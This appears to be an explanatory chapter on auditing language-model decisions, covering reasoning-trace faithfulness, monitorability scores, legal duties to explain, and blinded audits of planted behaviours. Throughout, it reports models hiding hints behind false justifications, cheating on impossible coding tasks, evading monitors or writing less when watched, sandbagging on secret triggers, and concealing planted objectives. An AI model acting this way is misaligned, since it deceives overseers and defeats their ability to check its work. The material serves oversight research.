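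A reasoning trace can leave out factors that affected the answer, and a summary of the trace can leave out more. If the summary of a loan decision doesn't mention the postcode, either the trace didn't mention it or the model that wrote the summary dropped it, and the auditor can't tell which. A summary that gives the postcode as a reason is more informative, but its wording is still the summarising model's. Summaries can also be missing altogether, as up to 80% were on long simulated cyber tasks in AISI's tests of Astra. An auditor should report how many replies came without a summary, because those replies may differ from the rest.

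A token count gives only the length of the reasoning, but an auditor can compare lengths across files. Suppose otherwise identical files average 300 reasoning tokens with one postcode and 900 with another. If repeated runs of the same file don't vary that much, the postcode changed how much the model wrote before deciding. The count doesn't show what the extra 600 tokens were about, or whether they helped the applicant.

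### Planting a hint and looking for it in the trace

Even a complete and readable trace can leave out something that changed the answer. To measure how often this happens, researchers plant a cue in the prompt, confirm that it changes the answer, and check whether the trace mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin et al. (2023) added cues that could sway the answer to prompts asking GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to reason in writing. In one test, the right answer to every solved example in the prompt was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The models hardly ever mentioned the cue and instead wrote plausible arguments for the wrong option.

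Developers have since trained models to reason in writing before they answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested two of these models in April 2025. They gave the models hints about the answers to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and did not mention using the hints.

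A model can leave out a hint without making up its reasons, however. A hint that the answer is D might lead the model to examine D first and find a real argument for it. That argument could have led to the answer even though the trace omits the hint. According to Exame, a 2026 paper by Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. The 25% and 39% therefore measure how often models disclosed the hint, and the share of traces that contain genuine reasoning may be higher.

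An auditor with access to traces can run the same kind of test on a postcode. Suppose the model rejects an application in 50% of runs with the first postcode and 80% with the second, with nothing else changed. Nobody can tell which individual rejections the second postcode caused, because many would have happened anyway. But if it never makes a rejection less likely, then at least

(0.80 − 0.50) / 0.80 = 37.5%

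of the rejections in the second group are due to it. Guan and colleagues use this minimum to score traces. If only 5 of 100 traces from those rejections give the postcode as a reason, the traces disclose at most 5 / 37.5, or about 13%, of the cases in which it made the difference.

The true share can be well above the minimum. In an example from the same paper, a model guesses among four options without a hint, so it picks the hinted option 25% of the time. With a hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks that option 85% of the time. The minimum is (85 − 25) / 85, or 71%, but the hint accounts for 80 / 85, or 94%. The gap shrinks as the rate without the hint approaches zero, so open-ended questions, where lucky matches are rare, make better tests than multiple-choice ones.

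Whoever reads the traces shouldn't know which version of the file produced each one. Guan and colleagues went further and told the model reading their traces that every prompt had contained the hint, even when it hadn't. Any difference in its verdicts could then come only from the traces.

### Cutting or altering the trace

Besides looking for what a trace omits, as hint tests do, researchers can test whether the model uses the reasoning in the trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut traces short at different points and made the model answer from what was left. They also inserted mistakes and let the model continue from there. On some tasks these changes often altered the answer, while on others the models mostly ignored their own reasoning. Larger and more capable models relied less on their reasoning on most of the tasks they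 studied.

In a loan decision, the trace might note that debts of 30,000 against an income of 40,000 come to 75%, that the lender's limit is 60%, and that the application therefore fails. The auditor changes "75%" to "55%" and lets the model finish. If it now approves, the written ratio affects the decision. If it still rejects, there are at least three possible explanations:

- The model ignored the ratio in the trace.
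- It noticed that 30,000 is not 55% of 40,000 and corrected the figure.
- Another fact in the file was enough for a rejection.

The auditor can tell the last two from the first by reading what the model writes next and repeating the test on a file with no other problems.

Cutting a reasoning trace short can also give misleading results. If the model gives the same answer when the second half of its trace is removed, it didn't need that half. But the removed text may still be accurate, because the model may have worked out the answer inside the network and then written down how it did so. A trace can also pass this test and still be incomplete, since the answer can depend on every line of a trace that omits the hint behind the model's reasoning.

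These tests require the auditor to edit the trace and have the model continue from the edited text. This is straightforward with an open-weight model that the auditor runs, but it isn't possible if the provider returns the trace only as a summary or in encrypted form.

### Scoring what a reader can detect

It is very hard to tell whether a trace reflects everything that went into an answer, but many audits don't require this, because an incomplete trace can still contain the one fact the auditor is looking for. Guan and colleagues therefore measure monitorability, which is how well a reader (the "monitor", usually another model) can predict a particular property of a model's behaviour. The score depends on both the model and the monitor, so a faithful trace in French counts as unmonitorable if the monitor can't read French.

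OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents the resulting 13 evaluations, which span 24 test environments. Some are intervention tests like the planted hint. In one, the researchers added details such as the user's gender to a model's stored memory, asked the model for advice on subjects such as personal finance, and checked whether the monitor could detect any influence of these details on the advice.

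Process tests use problems with only a few known solution methods. In one, the model must find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from how far it travels and how long it lasts. Experts listed three methods, each using particular results from relativity. The answer is hard to guess, so a model that gets it right almost certainly used one of the three, and the monitor looks for that method in the trace.

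Outcome tests use behaviour that researchers can confirm without the trace. In one, the model gets a coding task that is impossible to complete honestly. If its code passes the checks, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect this.

To score the monitor, Guan and colleagues multiply two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The monitor's true positive rate (TPR) is how often it flags cases that have the property, and its true negative rate (TNR) is how often it doesn't flag cases that lack it. The table shows why accuracy would be a poor substitute for these rates when only 1% of runs involve cheating.

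| Monitor | TPR | TNR | Accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 | 1 | 99% | 0 |
| Flags everything | 1 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Right in 90% of each kind of case | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.81 |

The monitor that never flags anything has higher accuracy than the useful one in the last row. Accuracy also changes with the number of cheating runs in the sample, while g-mean² doesn't, so researchers can use g-mean² to compare models that cheat at different rates. The measure differs slightly for two of the three types of test. For interventions, the true positive rate is relative to the minimum share explained above, and the true negative rate combines the runs with and without the intervention. Process tests have no clear negatives, because a wrong answer can follow a valid route, so the measure uses only the true positive rate.

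### What the evaluations found

Monitors that read only the trace did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and monitors that saw everything usually did best. Longer traces generally revealed more than shorter ones. Monitorability was generally quite low when monitors had only actions or short traces, which is discouraging for an auditor who has a one-word answer.

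Some traces revealed little. In one set of tests, Guan and colleagues removed the image that a question was about, or made every tool fail, and checked whether the model pretended to have done the task. A model can pretend without reasoning about it first, and some of the traces contained no sign of the pretense. Monitorability was also very low in a test of whether models side with the user when judging personal disputes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest trace score of the models compared, although its actions and answers were relatively revealing. The researchers used only OpenAI models as monitors, and acknowledge that this may have favored OpenAI's models.

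The researchers also asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, while keeping the original question, trace and answer in the conversation. Giving the monitor the model's new reasoning improved its predictions, particularly for models that had reasoned little the first time. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the reply. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, but they suggest that the reply to a follow-up question contains less information than the reasoning behind it. An outside auditor often gets only the reply.

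Seeing the reasoning trace can also make a monitor less accurate. Exame reports a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of runs where GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain why detection got worse, so the result may be peculiar to this test. A plausible reason in the trace may have made the action look acceptable. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. A sensible precaution is to judge the answer and the other records, and write down the verdict, before reading the trace.

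### Models that can control their traces

A trace is better evidence if the model can't easily choose what to leave out of it, and in March 2026 this seemed to be true. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* summarises a study of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary test question with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain relevant words, or adding a given word to every sentence. The models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. Often a model wrote in its trace that it was failing to comply, then continued to fail. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 among the models, with DeepSeek R1 ranked lowest.

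Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. This may be partly because a longer trace gives the model more chances to fail. If a model has a 99% chance of avoiding a forbidden word in each sentence, independently of the other sentences, it will avoid the word throughout a 10-sentence trace about 90% of the time, but throughout a 500-sentence trace less than 1% of the time.

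Six months later, the results were quite different. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in only 1.7% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that AISI's own test gave 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. These rates depend heavily on the instructions and the length of the traces, as Sol's two results show, so none of them is directly comparable with the 15.4% from March. In both tests, though, Astra had far more control than Sol.

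AISI's results of 2 December 2026 are closer to an auditor's concern because they deal with omission. 凤凰网 reports that AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The finding applies to models explicitly told to omit something. AISI gave no figures for how often models omit content in this way in ordinary use.

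OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning trace. Astra sometimes evaded monitors in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside text about something else, which suggests that the risk is largely confined to tasks that need little written reasoning. Most of the disputed answers in an audit probably come from such tasks.

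A model that can control its trace isn't necessarily deceptive. OpenAI's later study reports that, in some tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitoring. An unhelpful trace may simply mean that the model didn't need to write much.

Audit conditions can affect traces as well. OpenAI found that Astra wrote much less reasoning during a simulated attack when told that a monitor would read it, even though it wasn't told to hide anything. An auditor should therefore leave any mention of monitoring out of the prompt. Asking for openness may not help, because in one coding test a request to be more monitorable didn't make Astra's cheating easier to detect. Models can also suspect a test without being told. In an OpenAI study that Exame describes, six models wrote that they might be under evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the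 model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions analysed. Copying the format of real use, including the lender's own template, makes an audit prompt look less like a test.

### Imperfect evidence, or too fragile to use

People who defend reading traces mostly accept these limits. OpenAI argued in 2025 that traces were substantially more revealing than actions and answers in almost every setting it studied, and proposed using them alongside work on models' internals. Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to read traces fragile and concluded that developers should protect it. After Astra's release, TNW (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". On this view, developers could lose the incentive to keep traces readable if people dismiss them too early.

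The opposing worry is that traces are losing value faster than auditors can adjust. TNW also quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who called it "extremely concerning" that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems without written reasoning. If models write down less of what they do and have more control over what they write, a method that worked on last year's model may fail on this year's without any visible sign. In its safety overview, OpenAI concedes part of this and stresses the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the trace.

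Much of the disagreement about reading traces depends on the task. The case for reading them is strong when a model works through a long investigation, because it has to write a great deal and even recent models struggle to avoid mentioning a subject over tens of thousands of words. The sceptics have the better argument when the model gives a short answer to a question it could settle in a few forward passes.

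In either case, a mention is worth more than silence. Suppose an auditor thinks it as likely as not that the postcode influenced a rejection. Suppose also that the model mentions such influences 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with its hints, and never gives the postcode as a reason when it had no influence. If the trace doesn't mention the postcode, the probability of an influence becomes

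(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43%

which is hardly lower than the 50% the auditor started with. At DeepSeek R1's rate of 39%, it would be 38%. A trace that gives the postcode as a reason would make an influence certain under the same assumptions. Real traces are less tidy, since a model may copy out the whole address while listing what is in the file, or offer the postcode as a reason that changed nothing. The auditor should check how the trace uses it, then change the postcode and measure the approval rate.

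## From test results to a finding about one answer

After repeating a query, varying its layout and units, and reading any available reasoning, an auditor still has to state what the results show about the disputed answer. It is easy to claim more than the tests support, so the auditor should first decide what kind of claim to make.

### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
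|---|---|---|
| The answer is unstable | The same application gets a different decision 20% of the time | Repeats of exactly the same input |
| The answer depends on a named feature | A different postcode raises the approval rate | Paired tests that change only that feature, with a difference larger than the noise floor |
| A stated rule predicts new answers | The model rejects any file with a bankruptcy | A rule written down first, then tested on inputs that played no part in forming it |
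| A particular internal process produced the answer | The network converts both weights to grams and compares them | Evidence from inside the network |

Claims further down the table describe the process behind an answer in more depth, but they aren't necessarily more serious. If a lender's model approves the same application 60% of the time, the applicant can reasonably object that the decision depends partly on chance, and running the same application repeatedly is enough to support her complaint.

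With black-box access, an auditor can establish the first three kinds of claim but not a claim about the internal process, because different processes can give the same answers to every question. The auditor can still refute some claims about the process. For example, if a vendor says its model converts all weights correctly before comparing them, a run of wrong answers on mixed units shows that the model doesn't work as described.

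### An invented case: the overloaded van

This case and its results are invented. A haulage firm uses a language model to check loads. Each form gives the vehicle's limit on one line and the load on the next, and the model replies "approve" or "reject". The model approves a form with a limit of 900 kg and a load of 2 t. That load is 2,000 kg, more than twice the limit. The provider's records show no reasoning tokens, so the auditor has no trace to request.

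Before testing, the auditor writes down four accounts of what happened:

- Chance: the model normally rejects such loads, and this approval was a rare draw at the sampling step.
- Layout: the model takes the weight on the first line as the load and the weight on the second as the limit.
- Leniency: the model approves almost everything.
- Units ignored: the model compares 2 with 900 and finds that the load is smaller.

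The auditor then works out what each account predicts for three tests: sending the same form again, giving the load as 2000 kg, and swapping the weights so that a 900 kg load goes into a van with a 2 t limit.

| | 2 t load, 900 kg limit | 2000 kg load, 900 kg limit | 900 kg load, 2 t limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Reject | Reject | Approve |
| Chance | Mostly reject | Mostly reject | Mostly approve |
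| Layout | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| Leniency | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Units ignored | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| Result of 30 runs | 29 approvals | 1 approval | 27 rejections |

The layout predictions assume that the model mixes up the two lines. On the original form, it would then treat 900 kg as the load and 2 t as the limit, and approve. It would still approve if the form said 2000 kg instead of 2 t. If the auditor swapped the weights, the model would treat 2 t as the load and 900 kg as the limit, and reject it.

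The repeats rule out chance, because even a model that approved this form half the time would have only about a 3 in 100 million probability of approving it at least 29 times in 30. The leniency and mixed-up lines explanations both predict approval of the 2000 kg load, which the model rejected 29 times, so only "units ignored" fits all three results.

The first two tests had already eliminated the other accounts, but the last test also rules out one that wasn't on the list, in which the model can't interpret "t" and approves any load whose weight it can't interpret. Such a model would have approved the 900 kg load too. The 27 rejections are wrong in the opposite direction from the disputed approval, so no form of leniency explains them.

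Thirty runs leave some uncertainty about the rates. At 95% confidence for each figure, the model approves the original form at least 85% of the time, approves the 2000 kg version at most 15% of the time, and wrongly rejects the swapped version at least 76% of the time. Other versions of the layout account remain possible. For example, the software might cut off the "t" before the form reaches the model, which the auditor can check in the logged prompt.

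### From the repeats to the disputed approval

These rates describe what the model tends to do, but the haulage firm wants to know about one approval. The calculation used earlier for postcodes gives a minimum share of approvals that depended on the notation. Assuming that writing the load in kilograms never causes an approval that "2 t" would have prevented, that share is at least

(29/30 − 1/30) / (29/30) = 28/29 ≈ 97%

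With the pessimistic rates of 85% and 15%, the figure is still about 82%. If the disputed approval was a typical run of the same model version, the model would therefore very probably have rejected the load had the form said 2000 kg. The auditor can make this claim about this particular answer without knowing how the network compares weights.

### Two explanations that still fit

The test results fit a model that ignores units, but they also fit one that takes account of units in general but reads tonnes as kilograms. The second model would treat 2 t as 2 kg, so both would give the same answer on every form that uses only tonnes and kilograms.

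A test in pounds can distinguish a model that ignores units from one that misreads only tonnes. A load of 1,500 lb weighs about 680 kg, so it is within a 900 kg limit. The first model would compare 1,500 with 900 and reject the load, while the second would convert the pounds and approve it. The auditor should repeat this test and try several weights in pounds, since the model may also make mistakes with pounds for other reasons.

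If the model rejects these loads, the auditor can rule out the idea that only tonnes cause trouble. But a model that ignores units and a model that reads every unit as kilograms would give the same answer on every possible form, so black-box testing can't distinguish them.

### Testing a rule on new inputs

The auditor's candidate rule is that the model approves a load if its written number is no larger than the limit's written number. The rule fits the three tests, but this is weak support because the auditor chose it after seeing the results. A rule with random outputs would match the majority answer in all three tests one time in eight, so an auditor who tried ten such rules would have a 74% chance of finding at least one that fit.

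A fairer test uses inputs that had no part in forming the rule:

1. Write the rule so precisely that a clerk could apply it without seeing the model's answers.
2. Write down rival rules that fit the same results, along with simple ones such as "always approve".
3. Create new inputs by a fixed recipe, including some on which the rules disagree.
4. Record every rule's predictions before sending anything to the model.
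5. Score all the replies and publish the misses.

One rival explanation is that the model approves loads in tonnes and rejects loads in kilograms, regardless of the limit. This fits all three earlier results. The auditor creates ten new pairs of each of four kinds and sends each pair once.

| Kind of pair | Example: load, limit | Correct answer | Written numbers | Load's unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
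| Tonnes against kilograms, over the limit | 3 t, 750 kg | Reject | Approve | Approve | 10 approved |
| Kilograms against tonnes, within the limit | 600 kg, 5 t | Approve | Reject | Reject | 9 rejected |
| Both in tonnes, over the limit | 5 t, 2 t | Reject | Reject | Approve | 10 rejected |
| Both in kilograms, within the limit | 400 kg, 900 kg | Approve | Approve | Reject | 9 approved |

Comparing the written numbers predicts 38 of the 40 decisions. The correct answers, the rule about the load's unit, and "always approve" each match only 20. Random guessing would predict 38 or more correctly less than once in a billion attempts. At 95% confidence, comparing the written numbers predicts at least 85% of decisions on pairs made the same way.

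The loads in the first row range from 3 t to 40 t. A model that considered units but relied on them too little, somewhat like the models that Sasaki and colleagues tested, could approve a load slightly over the limit but should reject one far over it. This model approved even a 40 t load against a 900 kg limit, so the units seem to have little or no influence on these decisions.

Comparing rules matters because a high score can be meaningless, as it was for the monitor that never flagged anything. If 95% of a firm's real loads are within their limits and the model approves all of those, "always approve" predicts at least 95% of the model's decisions.

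An auditor who adds an exception to the rule to cover the two misses needs new pairs to test the amended rule. It might be better than the original, but a score of 40 out of 40 on the old pairs wouldn't show that, because the auditor used those pairs to form it.

### Wording the finding

A finding for the haulage firm could read:

> The system approved a 2 t load for a vehicle with a 900 kg limit. We sent the same form 30 more times to the same model version, and it approved the load 29 times. When we changed only the load's notation, from 2 t to 2000 kg, it approved the load in 1 of 30 runs. The original approval very probably depended on that notation. In 40 new tests with tonnes and kilograms, we correctly predicted 38 decisions by comparing the written numbers without converting them. We did not test other units, and these results do not establish how the model reaches its decisions internally.

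An appendix should give the model version, dates, settings, full prompts and every variant that the auditor tried, including those that had no effect.

The longer wording gives the vendor less to dispute than the shorter claim that the model approved the load because it doesn't understand units, and it still includes everything the haulage firm needs. Nobody tested understanding, and the tests covered only two units. The same model might well answer "1,000" when asked how many kilograms are in a tonne, and a lawyer for the vendor could demonstrate that in court.

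The report should support the phrase "very probably" with the 97% estimate, the lower figure of 82% and the assumptions behind both. A reader who doubts that the disputed approval was typical can then see which step to challenge.

### Common errors

As with layout tests, an auditor can mislead readers by trying many variants and reporting only the most striking. Suppose a model approves a borderline load 90% of the time, however the auditor words the form. In 30 runs of one wording, it has a 7% chance of giving 24 approvals or fewer. If the auditor tries 20 wordings, there is a 78% chance that at least one will get a result that low. Reporting only that wording would suggest an effect that doesn't exist, so the auditor should test the wording again with new queries.

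Another mistake is to generalise from one answer. Thirty runs of one form produce 30 replies about a single load. The 40 new pairs cover more loads, but the auditor chose equal numbers of each kind, and real shipments won't arrive in those proportions. If only 2% of the firm's forms mix tonnes and kilograms, this fault affects at most 2% of its decisions. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor needs a random sample of forms from the log. A vendor also can't defend the disputed approval by showing that its model is right 98% of the time, because this form belongs to a kind that the model usually gets wrong.

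A rule may also predict the model's decisions well without describing how the model makes them. Anyone could predict most of the 40 decisions by ignoring the units, but the network may work differently. It might represent the "t" correctly in an early layer and fail to use it later, or it might never represent it usefully. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to retrain the model, since the same training might not fix both faults, and to anyone who wants to apply the rule to pounds, which none of the 40 pairs included.

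### What EU law requires a decision-maker to explain

The freight case involves no personal data, so EU law on explanations is more relevant to the loan applicant. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that a system makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects.

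In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, the opposite of the actual assessment.

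The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a mathematical formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The system's complexity didn't excuse the company from explaining it. The Court added that, for profiling like this, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

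An auditor can use counterfactual tests to support a claim about how different data would have changed the result, because that claim is about named features. The phrase "procedure and principles actually applied", taken alone, might seem to require a claim about the internal process instead. However, the Court was considering a credit-scoring company, and its judgment doesn't settle how the same words apply to a language model whose internal procedure nobody can state.

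The word "actually" still rules out a plausible explanation that doesn't match the decision. A lender that passes on the model's own after-the-fact explanation risks giving one of these, and should test the explanation first. Many lenders use a model through an outside provider's interface, so they have to test it much as an auditor with black-box access would.

The Austrian court's expert had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose the formula, the values it had given the woman for each factor, and a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. If the list were detailed enough, someone could check whether the stated rule produced the recorded scores, which is close to testing a rule on new inputs. But such a list may contain other people's personal data, and the formula may be a trade secret. The Court decided that a company claiming such protection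 must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person can see.

The EU's AI Act has a separate right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires organisations that use certain high-risk systems to explain clearly what part the system played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were. The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR provision, it can cover a decision that a loan officer makes on the basis of a model's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

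To meet this duty, a lender needs more than test results. It also has to find out from staff and records whether the loan officer could overrule the model and whether anyone did. Tests can help explain the main elements of the decision by showing which facts in the file made a difference. Neither part of the wording clearly requires an account of the network's computation.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it doesn't yet help anyone in practice. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, delayed both the logging duties and the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides about the earlier proposal, explained that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody has a duty under Article 86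 before then. The same reasoning applies to the adopted dates.

Some applicants may have to wait longer. If a system was already on the market before the high-risk rules apply, the amended Act covers it only after a significant change to its design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A lender that later replaces its system's language model has arguably made a significant change, but the Omnibus doesn't mention this. The postponement doesn't affect the GDPR, so an applicant can already use Article 15 if the decision was fully automated.

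### Accountability when nobody knows the mechanism

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems people can't monitor undermine accountability, and that making AI more capable must not make it harder to scrutinise. They begin with incidents that year in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into other organisations' computers.

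Their argument is strongest when responsibility depends on why a system acted. An agent might enter another company's server because it mistook the server for part of a test, or despite having information that the server was off limits. The server's access log could look the same in both cases. Records from before the break-in might help distinguish them, but *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents without specifying what evidence they must keep.

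The argument has less force in the freight case. The haulage firm approved a load at more than twice the vehicle's limit, and it can accept responsibility for that without knowing what happened inside the network. It can also convert every weight to kilograms in ordinary software before the form reaches the model, which should help whether the model ignores all units or misreads only tonnes. Conversion wouldn't be enough on its own, because the model still approved the 2000 kg load once in 30 runs. The firm would do better to have the software compare the load with the limit as well.

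## What further access adds to an audit

The haulage firm's auditor could not tell from the answers whether the model ignores units or reads every unit as kilograms. Access to the network's internals might show which. Auditors disagree about whether they need such access, and developers have commercial and security reasons to refuse it.

### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues listed five limits of black-box audits in 2024. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms this way, answered each of them in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe.

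| Limit, according to Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody can try every input, so auditors choose by rules of thumb and miss unusual failures | Her audits use all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people |
| Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately | An audit decides whether something is going wrong, not where |
| Results can mislead, because a system can pass tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
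| Explanations based on inputs and outputs are often unreliable | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm |
| A failed test gives little help in fixing the system | Fixing it is an engineer's job, and an auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest |

Which of them is right depends on what "why" means. If a loan applicant wants to know whether her postcode made a difference, black-box access is enough. Casper and colleagues warn that many black-box methods fail to identify which features caused an output. That is a good objection to importance scores, but an auditor can measure the postcode's effect directly by changing only the postcode and comparing the result with the noise floor. Historical data can't replace this test. If a lender approved 60% of applicants from one postcode and 45% from another, differences in income may explain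 the gap.

Casper and colleagues are right that inputs and outputs alone can't show why a model gave an answer, if "why" means the computation inside the network. O'Neil doesn't really dispute this. She calls understanding "a misleading and unattainable goal" and would leave it out of the audit. Leaving it out is reasonable when the complaint is about unequal treatment, but it means that a vendor's claim about how its model works goes unchecked. Neither side trusts the reasons a model gives when asked.

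Historical data also contains only past cases, so it can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one application in 50,000, a log of 10,000 decisions has an 82% chance of containing no example of it. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows which tests an auditor will run can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

O'Neil arguably has more than black-box access. The companies that use the algorithms give her their records, sometimes because a regulator insists. Casper and colleagues would probably count this as "outside-the-box" access.

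### Finding a behaviour that someone planted

Researchers can measure how much further access helps an audit by planting a behaviour in a model and asking someone else to find it. Anthropic's 2025 study of hidden objectives was an early blinded experiment of this kind, and later researchers drew on it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess gave 56 models. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool.

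| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Asking the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's reply for it | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

With the three best tools, a second model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools did no better than ordinary chat, so the variety of prompts mattered more than access to the model's internals. An auditor with only a chat interface can't use any of these three tools, so the 35.5% figure is the relevant one.

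These scores may understate how useful the white-box tools are. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent, because the agent used the tool too little, couldn't tell signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A skilled human team might do better with the same tool.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models had learned it from 40,000 documents describing it, and others from example conversations. With the weaker training against confessing, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the models trained on documents. It helped much less on those trained on conversations, and most of that benefit disappeared with the stronger training. An auditor therefore can't treat any of these rates as the chance of finding a fault that nobody planted.

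### Models that pretend to be weaker

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model conceals what it can do. A red team of researchers prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify the ones that were sandbagging. Two of the models did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The red team also gave some models harmless but odd habits, to mislead the auditors into making false accusations.

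In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes (small classifiers) to look for deception in the models' activations. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models on a few correct answers. The percentages are the team's estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
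|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitates a smaller model on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on one set of security tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. These totals are too small to compare the two kinds of access, since tossing a coin for each model would get at least two right 81% of the time. The change in the verdict on Cedar is more informative. The team's first report named Cedar as the only model safe to deploy, but training it on a single correct demonstration made its scores jump, which exposed an ability it had been hiding.

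Cedar is another case of underdetermination. A model that can't count the musical instruments in a list may give the same wrong answer as one that can but is imitating a weaker model. Taylor and colleagues found that one correct demonstration restored both sandbaggers to full performance. But it sometimes raised harmless models' scores too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

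Oak did badly when its tool descriptions were indented by the usual four spaces, and well when they were indented by two. An auditor who tested different layouts might have found this trigger by luck, but only if they thought to change the indentation.

The probes picked up signs of deception in one sandbagger, but they also reacted to harmless double negatives. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, so the first phase shows how auditors fared when they had white-box access but mostly used black-box methods.

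Taylor and colleagues say that their models best represent a developer who sets out to fool an auditor. A model that began to sandbag by itself might be easier to catch, because it might reason about its plan in writing, or harder, because it might adapt to the auditor's methods. The haulage firm's model made an ordinary mistake. Nobody trained it to hide its trouble with units, and resending the form with the load in kilograms was enough to expose the problem.

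### When a model recognises a test

A black-box audit shows how a model behaves in practice only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists guaranteed faithfulness to the system's behavior in practice as an advantage of these audits, but a model may answer differently when it detects signs of a test, just as it may when a table is rewritten as a paragraph.

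Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of cases when it detects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of the auditor's prompts as tests, the auditor will measure

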